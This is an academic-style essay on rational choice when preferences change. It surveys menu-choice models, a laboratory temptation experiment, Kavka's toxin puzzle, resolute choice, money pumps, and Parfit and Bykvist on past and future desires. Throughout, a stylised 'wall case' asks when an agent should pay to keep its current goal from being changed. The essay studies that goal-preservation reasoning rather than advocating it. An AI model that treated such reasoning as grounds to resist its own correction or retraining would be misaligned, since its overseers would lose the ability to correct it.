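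In their 2005 paper, Gul and Pesendorfer turned to agents who always give in. They replaced Set Betweenness with a stricter axiom, No Compromise, under which the combined menu is exactly as good as A or exactly as good as B. Turned-down options now make no difference, so the agent cares only about what it will end up choosing. A complete and transitive ranking that satisfies No Compromise is the ranking of someone who predicts later choices made by a different standard and evaluates them by today's. For a single later choice, this Strotz form is

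W(A) = max u(x), taken over the items x in A that maximise v

Tomorrow the person will choose from the menu by maximizing utility v, breaking any ties by today's utility u, and today she values the menu by the u of that choice. A naive person can satisfy the same axioms, because her choices among menus may fit her mistaken forecast perfectly. To identify sophisticated choice, Gul and Pesendorfer therefore added a condition that involves her later choices. She must be indifferent between having a menu and having only the item she will in fact choose from it.

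### The wall as a menu

In the wall case, if the agent lets its goal change, u is the blue function and v is the green one. Choosing from {blue, green} by Tuesday's utility, the agent picks green, which has a value of 0 under Monday's utility. From {blue} it can only pick blue, which has a value of 10 under Monday's utility.

W({blue, green}) = u(green) = 0

W({blue}) = u(blue) = 10

The agent would therefore pay up to 10 on Monday for the smaller menu. If it could instead keep its goal by paying 1, it would pay no more than 1 for the smaller menu.

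Other agents facing the same two paints value the menus differently. In the table, the agent with self-control has the blue function as u and is tempted by green with strength 4.

| Agent on Monday | {blue} | {green} | {blue, green} | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will still want blue on Tuesday | 10 | 0 | 10 | Neither more nor fewer options |
| Will want green, values walls by Monday's goal | 10 | 0 | 0 | Up to 10 to remove green |
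| Will resist green at a cost | 10 | 0 | 6 | Up to 4 to remove green |
| Equally likely to want either, values walls by Tuesday's goal | 5 | 5 | 10 | Up to 5 to keep green available |

Every agent in the table ranks menus completely and transitively and makes no prediction errors. Yet two would give something up to restrict their later selves, and one would give something up to keep options available for whatever it comes to want. Consistency alone therefore doesn't favour protecting the present goal.

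The same agent can value both flexibility and commitment. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to allow a preference for commitment in some contingencies. For example, a person might leave next week's choice of dinner open but lock up the whisky. Such an agent still acts as if it had coherent beliefs about its possible future preferences, and its choices among menus determine the set of those preferences almost uniquely.

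The second agent in the table may not have changed its goal at all. Gul and Pesendorfer prefer a reading on which its ranking stays the same. At both dates, the agent's first choice is to have only blue paint, its second is to paint the wall green when both paints are available, and its last is to paint the wall blue when both are available, because resisting green is too hard. This reading fits the same choices on Monday and Tuesday. Its advantage, they say, is that removing the temptation makes the agent better off by its preferences at every date, whereas on Strotz's reading, removing it helps Monday's self at the expense of Tuesday's.

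Reading the agent's preferences as unchanging would make it easier to judge a tax or a ban, but that doesn't show that Tuesday's self agrees. The wall case stipulates two functions that depend only on colours and money, so the unchanging reading doesn't describe this agent, even if an observer could never tell the difference. Someone who wants to know whether a goal has changed has to consider what the agent is pursuing as well as what it chooses.

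Menu choices may also be poor evidence of temptation. *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference* argues that temptation may remove the wish to commit, since a person who already craves the hamburger won't book the vegetarian restaurant. The method then works only if she chooses her menu when nothing tempts her. Noor (2011), in *Temptation and Revealed Preference*, therefore models an agent who can be tempted even when ranking menus.

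### What people do with menus

In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (2018), Séverine Toussaert tested these theories on 120 people in a laboratory at New York University. She needed a temptation that people could not satisfy as easily elsewhere, so she used gossip. Each participant wrote down an incredible or strange event in their life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter read it in front of everyone with a show of surprise. The participants then spent about 45 minutes on a tedious task, watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments they had to enter the last number they had seen, for $2 per correct answer. Anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the five answers.

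Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access to it, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, the computer gave them the free choice regardless of their ranking. Otherwise it drew a menu at random, with better odds for the ones they ranked higher. This let Toussaert observe how people used the free choice even when they had preferred not to have it.

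| Ranking of the menus | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| No story, then free choice, then story (costly self-control) | 35.8% |
| Free choice strictly first (flexibility) | 34.2% |
| No story and free choice tied, then story (no temptation) | 9.2% |
| No story, then story, then free choice (guilt) | 6.7% |
| Story, then free choice, then no story | 4.2% |
| Other rankings | 10.0% |

Three participants (2.5%) gave the ranking that fits the Strotz form, with no story first and the other two menus tied. Random answers would have produced it 7.7% of the time. About as many people wanted to keep the choice as wanted to remove a temptation they could resist. Two fifths of the sample violated Set Betweenness by ranking the free choice either first or last.

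Someone who expects to give in some of the time could also have the self-control ranking. Toussaert therefore asked participants how likely they were to read the story, and paid them $2 if they correctly guessed what another person with the same ranking would do. Almost all of the self-control group predicted that they would resist. When they faced the choice, only one of them read the story, compared with over 20% of the other participants.

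The first ranking gave people no strict incentive to report a tie, so some of these preferences may have been indifference. When Toussaert asked how much money or how many extra minutes of work people would give up to lose the choice, 58% of the self-control group would give up something, though the offers went no higher than 50 cents. Accounting for such answers could lower the share of self-control types to as little as 23%. Demand for restrictions looks even weaker outside the laboratory. *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides, notes that behavioural economists created most formal commitment devices.

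The experiment is good evidence that people in the same situation differ over whether to restrict their later choices. It is weaker evidence about changes of goal, because no participant's goals changed during the two hours in the laboratory, and there may have been few Strotz types only because gossip is easy to resist.

### Consistency when tastes depend on the past

The menu models mostly deal with one later choice. When an agent chooses many times and its tastes depend on what it has already done, theorists need to specify which earlier events matter. In Haskell (2026), *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, the agent ranks pairs of a past history and a plan for the future, so it can compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after a happy one.

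Keeping track of whole histories quickly becomes unmanageable, so Haskell groups them. He treats two histories as the same if they lead to the same physical situation, if the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and if this remains true after any further event they share. In the wall case, the agent need only remember whether it paid. Stigler and Becker had to assume that a stock of musical skill was worth tracking, whereas Haskell derives what to track from the agent's preferences. His method also answers part of the redescription objection, since it distinguishes histories only where the agent's preferences do. However, it relies on comparisons between different pasts, which nobody can offer an agent as a choice.

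Haskell states dynamic consistency for such preferences as follows. Let h be the history so far, c what the agent consumes now, and s the situation that comes next. Let f and g be two plans for the time after that. If, for every s,

(h, c, s) followed by f(s) ≽ₜ₊₁ (h, c, s) followed by g(s)

then at time t, after history h, the agent ranks consuming c and following f at least as high as consuming c and following g. Tastes may change with the history as much as one likes, as long as the earlier ranking of plans agrees with the later one.

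The wall agent that uses current-goal evaluation violates this axiom. If it pays nothing, it will rank a green wall above a blue one on Tuesday. The axiom therefore requires it to rank "pay nothing, then paint green" above "pay nothing, then paint blue" on Monday. But on Monday it uses the blue function, which ranks them the other way round. An agent that uses goal-of-the-time evaluation ranks them as the axiom requires.

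Satisfying the axiom still doesn't determine whether the agent pays, because the axiom compares only plans with the same current consumption, and paying the fee changes current consumption. If this agent values any wall it wants at 10, it lets its goal change, as before. Another agent might value a wanted blue wall at 10 and a wanted green wall at only 5. It gets 9 from paying and 5 from not paying, so it keeps its goal. Both agents satisfy the axiom.

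## 1983 to 2022: plans, commitment and the charge of exploitability

Strotz's consumer and Hammond's addict act on whatever preferences they have at the time. An earlier decision affects them only by changing which options are left. Most people give their decisions more weight. Someone who decides on Monday to paint a wall blue will usually regard the matter as settled on Tuesday. From the 1980s, philosophers debated whether a past decision can give an agent a reason to act that its present wants do not. If it can, an agent that gives up a goal might still achieve it by carrying out a plan it made while it had the goal.

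### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she intends to. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get paid, and she can change her mind once the money is in her account.

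She would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't affect that, so she will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. Since she knows this at midnight, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink it. She can't intend to drink tonight while planning to change her mind tomorrow, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink the toxin.

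Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions at will, just as they can't believe whatever it would be useful to believe. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself. Someone offered a million dollars to intend to drink the toxin has a reason to have the intention but no reason to drink it. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

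The agent in the wall case faces a similar difficulty if it wants to save the fee and still have a blue wall. It would have to let its goal change on Monday night while intending to paint the wall blue on Tuesday, when it will want green. If Kavka is right, it may be unable to form that intention, because it can foresee having no reason to act on it. But nobody in Kavka's story ever wants the toxin drunk for its own sake, whereas the agent does want the wall to be blue on Monday. The dispute is about whether that earlier desire still gives the agent a reason to paint the wall blue on Tuesday.

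### Plans and the cost of reconsidering

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains why people form intentions ahead of time. They have little time to deliberate when they have to act, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Their plans are usually partial. Someone who decides to paint a wall blue on Tuesday may not yet have chosen the shade or the shop. Because she has a plan, she knows what she still has to work out and can dismiss options that don't fit, such as lending her ladder to a neighbour that day. If she reopened the question whenever she noticed another colour she liked, she would have to repeat her deliberation and might upset arrangements that depended on the plan.

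According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman therefore holds that there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. This pressure is most useful when the options have no clear ranking. In an example from John Broome, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and he may reasonably turn back when he gets there. But turning back at the mountain is worse than never having left, because by then he has damaged his son's trust. He would have avoided this result by planning either to obey or to stay home, and then keeping to that plan.

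Abraham's values stay the same throughout. When an agent's goal changes, its plan is arguably flawed because it no longer leads to anything the agent wants. Bratman also asks planners to consider how they will feel once the plan is complete and, other things equal, to avoid changes of plan that they will regret. This helps the would-be saver, who will regret spending her retirement contribution. But an agent that has permanently come to want a green wall will regret on Tuesday evening having painted it blue, and will have no regrets if it is green. Bratman's view therefore gives people good reason to resist a passing temptation, but much less reason to carry out a plan after a lasting change of goal.

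### When the blue paint is already in the shed

People often start carrying out a plan before they change their minds. Suppose the agent bought blue paint for 2 on Monday, its goal changed overnight, and green paint costs another 2. On Tuesday, buying and using green paint gives a value of 10 − 2 = 8 from that point on, while using the blue paint gives 0, so the agent should buy the green. The 2 it spent on Monday doesn't affect the comparison, because that money is gone whichever colour it uses.

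The earlier purchase can still give the agent a reason to finish. If it preferred green by only 1.5, it should use the blue paint it already has, since buying green would cost more than the improvement is worth. A promise to a neighbour, or a deposit the agent would forfeit by cancelling, can give it a similar reason, because these affect what will happen if it stops.

The sunk-cost error is to count money already spent as a further reason to continue. If the agent prefers green by 3 and switching costs 2, switching leaves it 1 better off. If it also counts the 2 it spent on the blue paint as a cost of switching, it will think switching leaves it 1 worse off, and will paint the wall a colour it likes less to justify a purchase it can't undo.

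Philosophers disagree about whether such waste is irrational. *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time* (Andreou 2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's example of Larry, who is choosing between becoming a professional footballer and staying at home with his children. He can't rank one above the other, and a difference of $200 wouldn't settle it. He decides on football and buys a ball and net for $200. Ten minutes later he phones the manager of Barcelona to say that he will be a stay-at-home dad instead. Tenenbaum admits that this looks foolish but denies that it is irrational, unless Larry changes his mind so often that he ruins his finances.

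Andreou thinks this is too lenient. If repeated changes of mind take Larry from a good financial position to a merely satisfactory one, she argues, he has gone wrong even though he can still pay his bills. She also suggests that someone choosing between options he can't rank should aim for a result that no other available result beats. Larry doesn't achieve this, because he could have stayed at home without buying a useless football net, which would have been better. Her criticism relies on a standard that Larry himself accepts, since he always prefers having the $200 to wasting it. It would be harder to criticise someone whose goal changed without warning, because his purchase would have made sense when he made it.

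An agent that foresees the change can take the waste into account, so an investment that suits only its current goal can give it a new reason to keep that goal. This is true even of the agent that uses goal-of-the-time evaluation, which gives its present wants no special authority and let its goal change in the original wall case. If it already has the blue paint, paying 1 to keep its goal leads to a blue wall worth 9. If it doesn't pay, it will want green and have to buy green paint, which leaves it with 8. It therefore pays. If it had bought only brushes, which work with any colour, it would still let the goal change.

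### Keeping the plan and letting the goal go

Edward McClennen makes the strongest claims for plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which defends resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan it ranks highest at the outset and carries it out, even if its later preferences favour something else. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives an example. At the start of a coffee break, someone wants to watch one episode of a TV series and then go back to work. She knows that after one episode she will want a second, and that after a second she will wish she had stopped at one. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and watches nothing, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none. A resolute chooser watches one episode and then goes back to work as planned.

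McClennen recommends resolute choice when the agent, at every date, ranks its result at least as high as the result of sophisticated choice, and at some dates ranks it higher. The television viewer and the agent in the wall case both meet this condition.

| Way of choosing | What happens | Worth by the blue function | Worth by the green function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Pays 1, keeps its goal, paints blue | 9 | −1 |
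| Resolute | Pays nothing, comes to want green, paints blue | 10 | 0 |
| Naive | Pays nothing, comes to want green, paints green | 0 | 10 |

The sophisticated and resolute agents both end up with a blue wall, but the resolute one saves the fee, so it does better by either function. Even an agent that judges the future entirely by what it wants on Monday therefore has reason to pay to protect its goal only if it can't rely on itself to keep to the plan and paint the wall blue after it has stopped wanting to.

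David Gauthier reached a similar position by assessing whole ways of deliberating instead of single acts. He used David Hume's story of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The farmer whose crop ripens later would help his neighbour now if he expected help in return. But once the neighbour's crop is in, the neighbour will do best by staying at home. The other farmer can foresee this, so both harvest alone. They would both do better if the neighbour were known to keep his word. Gauthier concluded that it can be rational to carry out an assurance even when breaking it would serve one's preferences better at the time.

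His test is whether the agent will do at least as well by keeping the assurance as it would have done by never giving one. If we apply this test to Monday's plan, the resolute agent passes on Tuesday, because painting the wall blue is worth 0 by the green function. Without the plan, the agent would have paid the fee on Monday and ended up with an outcome worth −1.

Gauthier and McClennen also hold that someone who did well to adopt the plan of drinking Kavka's toxin should go through with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who find this conclusion absurd will count it against the two philosophers' view. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticised both philosophers' answers, which depend on the connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out.

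### What counts in favour of blue on Tuesday

The obvious objection is that when Tuesday comes, the resolute agent has no reason to paint the wall blue. It has green paint, wants a green wall, and no longer has Monday's goal. A defender can reply that the agent saved the fee only because it is the sort of agent that keeps to its plans. An agent with the same foresight but without that disposition would have paid the fee on Monday and ended up with a blue wall and less money.

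*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* argues that this reply fails when preferences change. The farmers want the same things from start to finish, so there is a fixed standard for judging which way of deliberating serves each of them best. The agent in the wall case has no such standard, because the best policy is to save the fee and paint the wall blue by the blue function, but green by the green function. If the agent asks on Tuesday which policy best serves what it wants then, it will pick one that releases it from Monday's plan.

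Gauthier later pointed out that people who are tempted often still want to resist similar temptations in the future. The viewer who craves a second episode today may want to watch only one tomorrow. But she could consistently favour making an exception today and stopping at one every day after that, unless she also wants to treat similar cases alike. The wall agent may disagree with its earlier self even about future cases, since it may want every wall to be green from now on.

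McClennen instead compares the agent's successive selves to people who cooperate for mutual benefit, but it is hard to say who made the agreement. If Tuesday's self is a separate agent, it never agreed to anything, like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested half his field unasked. If it is the same agent as on Monday, it has changed its mind about what it wants from the deal. A farmer who promised to help his neighbour has no reason to insist on helping if the neighbour has taken a dislike to him and would rather work alone.

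Many real temptations are easier to explain. The television viewer may want to get her work done all along and merely lose sight of this for a few minutes. If so, stopping after one episode serves what she really wants, and no special theory of plans is needed. Sometimes the later preference deserves more weight. A woman who resolved to give birth without an epidural may ask for one during labour, and her later preference may better reflect what she cares about. Neither explanation applies to the wall case, where the underlying goal changes by stipulation.

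Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, objects that resolute choice seems plausible only until someone explains how it works. He considers six explanations and rejects them all as ways to escape exploitation. Several of them change the wall case into a different case:

- Adopting the plan might make the agent want blue again on Tuesday. It would then have kept its goal after all, without paying the fee.
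- Adopting the plan might make it unable to paint the wall green. That is precommitment, and it should appear on the decision tree as a separate option on Monday.
- The agent might care about sticking to its plans as well as about colours. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about this for its own sake, because the bare fact of having made a decision is no reason to carry it out. Some people do take pride in keeping promises to themselves, but the agent in the wall case cares only about the wall and the fee.

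Gustafsson also considers a milder rule, on which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers not to. This rule doesn't help, because on Tuesday the agent prefers not to keep to its plan. An agent that keeps to it anyway paints the wall blue although, all things considered, it would rather paint it green. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational.

Even if he is wrong about that, a resolute agent's willingness to follow Monday's plan has to last overnight. The agent should pay the fee if the chance that it won't last is above one in ten, the same threshold as for an uncertain change of goal. With resolute choice, an agent can safely give up its other goals only if it can count on staying resolute, and on Monday it may have as much reason to protect its resolve as it had to protect its goal.

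### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Some philosophers have tried to justify consistency by pointing to the losses that inconsistent agents can suffer. A money pump is a series of trades that leads someone to pay for something she could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's example, an academic in 1955 has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much better. She would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because the higher title is worth the small loss of pay, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange, so after three she has her original offer back and is $60 poorer.

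Her preferences form a cycle at a single time, but an agent whose goals change may have an orderly ranking each day and still lose money. Suppose the wall agent can't prevent its goal from changing and starts with a tin of green paint. On Monday it wants blue, so it pays a trader 1 to swap the green paint for blue. On Tuesday it wants green, so it pays another 1 to swap back. It ends up with a green wall and 2 less money, an outcome worth −2 by the blue function and 8 by the green one. Refusing both trades would have been worth 0 and 10, so it has done worse by both functions.

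The trick works on a naive agent, which expects to use the blue paint. A sophisticated agent foresees on Monday that it will swap back. By the blue function, accepting the first trade leads to −2 and refusing it leads to 0, so the agent refuses. It also refuses if it uses goal-of-the-time evaluation, because accepting then leads to 8 and refusing to 10. The trader earns nothing under either rule.

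Foresight helps the academic less. In a version that Gustafsson developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, the payment comes first. Applied to her contracts, it starts with the dean offering to let her keep the full professorship if she pays him a small sum now. If she refuses, he offers her the associate post in exchange for the professorship, and if she refuses that too, he offers the assistant post. If she turns down all three offers, she keeps the full professorship without paying. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take the assistant post at the last offer. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between the associate post and the assistant post, and would take the associate one. That makes her first choice one between the full professorship minus a small payment and the associate post, so she pays. She has reasoned correctly at every step, yet she has paid for a post she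 could have kept for free.

The wall case resembles this version. The sophisticated agent pays the fee to get a blue wall, though it could have paid nothing on Monday and still painted the wall blue on Tuesday. So the agent that protects its goal pays for something it could have had for free, while the agent that lets its goal change and paints the wall green pays nothing. Anyone able to threaten the agent's goal could exploit this by charging almost 10 to leave the goal alone. If exploitability were always a sign of irrationality, it would count against goal preservation here.

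Gustafsson doesn't claim that it is always such a sign. His arguments hold preferences constant across the series of choices, and he sees nothing irrational in revising them. The academic has all her conflicting preferences at once, so Gustafsson can trace her loss to a fault in a single set of preferences. Neither the wall agent's Monday ranking nor its Tuesday ranking has this kind of fault. The agent loses because it has one ranking after the other, and calling that irrational takes a separate requirement that connects preferences at different times.

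*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) expresses doubt that exploitability proves irrationality, even when preferences are cyclic. It grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, arguing that an action's rationality is a local matter.

### One agent or two

David Christensen raised a similar doubt about changing beliefs in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991). Philosophers had argued that some ways of changing one's degrees of belief are irrational because a bookmaker could exploit them with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the bettor a loss. Christensen compared a person whose beliefs differ between two times with two people who disagree at the same time.

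Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks the chance is 30%. Ann is glad to pay $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, since she values it at $7. Ben is glad to sell such a ticket for $4, since he expects it to cost him $3. A bookmaker who buys Ben's ticket and sells it to Ann makes $2 whether or not it rains. Ann and Ben together are certain to lose that $2, but this doesn't make it irrational for them to disagree. The sums are the same if Ann and Ben are the same person on two different days. Ordinary forgetting can also expose people to such losses. Someone who knows what she ate this morning expects to be less sure of it in a year, and a bookmaker could profit from that, but it isn't irrational of her to forget.

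The comparison carries over to goals. Two housemates who share their money might each pay the trader 1, one to get blue paint and the other to get the green paint back. They should talk before the trader returns, but neither is irrational for liking a different colour. A critic might reply, correctly, that people care about their own future money in a way they needn't care about a housemate's. This gives someone a good reason to avoid trades that she will later reverse. But she already has this reason on Monday, and she needs only foresight to act on it, not the same preferences on both days.

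Brian Hedden takes this line of thought further in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), which argues that all requirements of rationality apply at a single time. On his view, what an agent ought to do now depends on its present attitudes, and its past and future attitudes matter only insofar as it now has beliefs about them or cares about them. As Gustafsson reports, Hedden answers the charge of exploitability by pointing to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both players act rationally by defecting, but they end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. The bad joint result therefore doesn't show that either player was irrational, and the same may be true of one person's successive selves.

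Gustafsson replies that the players are in a dilemma only because they want different things. In his money pumps, the agent has the same preferences at every choice and knows what it chose before, so its successive selves should have no trouble coordinating. This reply defends his own argument well, but it doesn't apply to the wall case, where the agent on Monday and the agent on Tuesday want different things.

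If Hedden is right, the agent may rationally pay to protect its goal on Monday, and if it hasn't paid, it may rationally paint the wall green on Tuesday. The goal-preservation claim can still be true, because it concerns what an agent has reason to do while it still has the goal. But Hedden's view gives little basis for criticizing Abraham for turning back at the mountain, or Larry over his football net, if each of their decisions was reasonable when they made it. Anyone who thinks they went wrong needs another explanation.

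### Agents who want to be steady

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, treats preferences as dispositions to choose and distinguishes them from the more basic desires behind them. Someone choosing an apartment may want space, quiet and a low rent, and these desires may not settle how much space to give up for more quiet or a lower rent. Several rankings of the apartments could then fit her desires equally well.

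She starts with apartment A. At first she ranks C above B and B above A, so she exchanges A for B and then B for C. Then her ranking changes and she likes A best, even with a $25 fee for going back, so she pays the fee and returns to A. Each ranking was transitive and a reasonable way of balancing her desires, but she has paid $25 for an apartment she could have kept for free. Having a transitive ranking at every moment protects her from this kind of loss only if the ranking also stays the same over time.

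She could also protect herself by letting her preferences shift and turning down the last exchange, if she forms a preference at that point for keeping what she has. Thoma therefore argues that the danger of exploitation gives a reason to have stable preferences only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. These agents would frustrate that desire if they avoided exploitation by changing their preferences at the last minute. A forgetful person may also find it safer to stick to one ranking, since she might not notice that an exchange completes a losing series. But that advantage disappears if she knows all her choices in advance, and a fixed ranking restricts her even when nobody is trying to exploit her.

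The apartment hunter's basic desires stay the same while her preferences shift. In the wall case the basic desire itself changes, so a wish for stability has more to outweigh. Suppose the agent gives an extra value s to choosing the same colour on Tuesday as it would have chosen on Monday, and still has this wish on Tuesday. If it uses goal-of-the-time evaluation and s is below 10, paying the fee is worth 9 + s and not paying is worth 10, so it protects its goal whenever s is above 1. If it hasn't paid, however, it will paint the wall blue on Tuesday only if s is above 10, because s must outweigh the whole value of a green wall. A mild wish for stability can therefore lead an agent to protect a goal it still has without being strong enough to make it act on that goal after losing it.

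## 1984 to 2019: how much past and future preferences should count

If Hedden is right that only present attitudes affect what an agent should do now, the agent in the wall case may ignore on Monday what it will want on Tuesday. Nagel (1970) had instead argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* that reason requires people to consider their future interests, because the present is just one time among others.

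Someone going to Italy next summer will have a reason to speak Italian there. On Nagel's view, she therefore has a reason to learn it now, even if she doesn't feel like it. In *Nagel's Internalism*, Piper describes such a reason as timeless, because the same holiday is a reason to enrol in a beginners' course now and to speak the language in Italy later. If people had only dated reasons, which hold at only one time, this traveller could rationally act now in ways that would make her trip harder, as though her future self were less real than her present one.

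The wall case differs from the Italian holiday because the traveller is going to Italy whether or not she studies, whereas the agent will have a reason to want a green wall only if it lets its goal change. If it pays the fee, that reason never arises, so it neglects nothing by paying. And if reasons are timeless, so that Tuesday's wish for green counts on Monday, then Monday's wish for blue should also count on Tuesday.

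### Parfit's two theories

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared two theories of what a person has most reason to do. On the self-interest theory, her ultimate aim should be for her own life to go as well as possible. She should care equally about every part of her future, and discount later events only because they are less certain. Parfit left open whether a good life is a happy one, one that fulfils her desires, or one that contains certain goods such as knowledge.

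On the present-aim theory, she has most reason to do what would best fulfil the desires she has when she acts. The simplest version uses those desires as they are, which amounts to current-goal evaluation. Another version uses the desires she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. Parfit preferred a critical version, which also rules out desires that are irrational in themselves and may require her to have certain other desires.

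In the wall case, the simplest present-aim theory gives the same verdicts as Hedden's view. The self-interest theory gives no clear verdict, even if we assume that a good life is one that fulfils desires. If the agent pays, it gets a wall that it wants on both days, whereas not paying fulfils only Tuesday's desire. Paying is better if Monday's desire still counts after the agent has lost it. If past desires count for nothing, only Tuesday's desire matters when the wall is painted, so not paying is better, yielding 10 rather than 9.

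Parfit used his own life to show why past desires are a problem for the self-interest theory. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. He lost the desire without coming to think less of poetry. If every desire in a life counts equally, those seventeen years gave him a strong reason to write poems even after he had no wish to. Most people find that hard to believe. But a defender of the theory who drops past desires has to explain why future desires should count as much as present ones, since the person doesn't have those now either.

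One possible explanation is that the person will still be there to enjoy or regret the result. This works for desires about one's own experiences, but many people also want things they will never experience. Someone who wants Venice to survive usually wants it to survive after her death too.

Parfit's more general objection was that the self-interest theory treats reasons as relative to persons but not to times. A person who follows it may ignore other people's desires because they aren't hers, but may not ignore the desires she will have next year because she doesn't have them yet. He argued that if a reason can have force for only one person, it can also have force at only one time. One can avoid the objection either by caring only about one's present aims or by caring equally about everyone's, so the theory can be challenged from both positions.

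### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's best-known case of a foreseen change of values, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. Because he is a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

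On the present-aim theory, the young man should sign the document, since this best serves what he wants now. If he later wants to keep the land, he would then have reason to try to get the document revoked. These conclusions are consistent because each concerns only what he has reason to do at the time.

On the self-interest theory, he should consider which arrangement would be best for his whole life. If happiness is what matters, he probably shouldn't sign, unless he would be miserable as a landowner. If fulfilling his desires is what matters, the answer depends on how strong those desires are and how long they last. Forty years of wanting to keep the land would outweigh ten years of wanting equally strongly to give it away.

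Parfit thought this kind of count misrepresents ideals. In an example he took from Nagel, a young man values spontaneity, sex and frequent risks but expects to value security, wealth and status in twenty years. Under the self-interest theory, he must weigh both sets of values equally, as if they were mere preferences, and so avoid signing petitions that might embarrass him in middle age. But the young man now thinks those later values are worthless, and Parfit considered it clearly irrational for him to give them the same weight as values he thinks are justified. If the young man expected to grow wiser, and could already tell which later view would be better justified, he would in effect hold that view now.

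This argument favors the young Russian's precaution because he thinks his socialism is better than what will replace it. It doesn't help the agent in the wall case, who wants a blue wall but has no view about whether blue is a better thing to want.

Parfit told the story mainly to discuss promises. The husband reaches middle age, loses his ideals and tells his wife he releases her from her promise. Normally the person who receives a promise can waive it, even if its terms say he can't, just as a general who orders his troops to attack and ignore any later order can still call off the attack. The wife can regard herself as still bound only if she thinks the man releasing her is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

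Parfit's account of personal identity gives some support to this way of thinking. He argued that what matters over time is the psychological links between a person's earlier and later life. The direct links, which he called connectedness, come in degrees. They are strong between today and next month, and much weaker between today and forty years from now. He concluded that a person may rationally care less about her distant future. One objection is that all of her future is equally hers. Parfit replied that all of a man's relatives are equally his relatives, including, as Darwin showed, the birds outside his window, but nobody thinks the birds should inherit as much as his children.

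A drawback of this conclusion is that a boy who starts smoking, knowing that he may suffer for it fifty years later, may no longer count as irrational. Parfit suggested criticising him on moral grounds instead, because he imposes on his later self a risk that it would be wrong to impose on anyone.

Weakened psychological connections give the agent in the wall case little reason to disregard its Tuesday self, because its memories, beliefs and dislike of paying all last overnight. It could treat that self as a stranger only if, like the nobleman, it regarded the lost goal as essential to who it is.

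### When the choice creates the preferences

The nobleman's ideals may fade whatever he does, but in other cases the choice itself determines what the person will want, so she can't find out what she will want and then choose accordingly. These cases have been especially difficult for philosophers who write about prudence, or looking after one's own good. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, held that we must use a man's own concept of the good to judge whether he led a prudent life. On this view, calling him prudent is a factual claim rather than an expression of our own values. But as Bricker pointed out, people's values change throughout their lives, so it is unclear how to identify a man's own concept of the good.

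Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considered someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't, so she will regret either choice. He argued that only her attitude to a life while she is leading it counts. How she would have felt about that life if she had never led it is irrelevant.

| Life | Her rating while leading it | Her rating if she leads the other life |
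|---|---|---|
| Married | 4 | 8 |
| Unmarried | 5 | 6 |

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will rate her life at 4 and the unmarried life at 6. If she stays unmarried, she will rate her life at 5 and the married life at 8. Bykvist's rule compares only the ratings she would give the life she is living, 4 and 5, so she should stay unmarried, even though she will wish she had married. The 8 doesn't count because she would give that rating without having experienced the marriage.

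In the wall case, this rule works like goal-of-the-time evaluation. It favors letting the goal change, and it requires a common scale for comparing ratings given in different lives.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist found that two principles that seem natural threaten to be incoherent together. The first is that a person's preferences determine what is better for her, and the second is that her desires determine what is good for her. A woman might like her married life while leading it but like the thought of being single even more, though she would dislike being single if she actually were. While she is married, her preferences imply that the single life is better for her. Yet the single life would be bad for her and the married life is good for her, so something bad would be better than something good.

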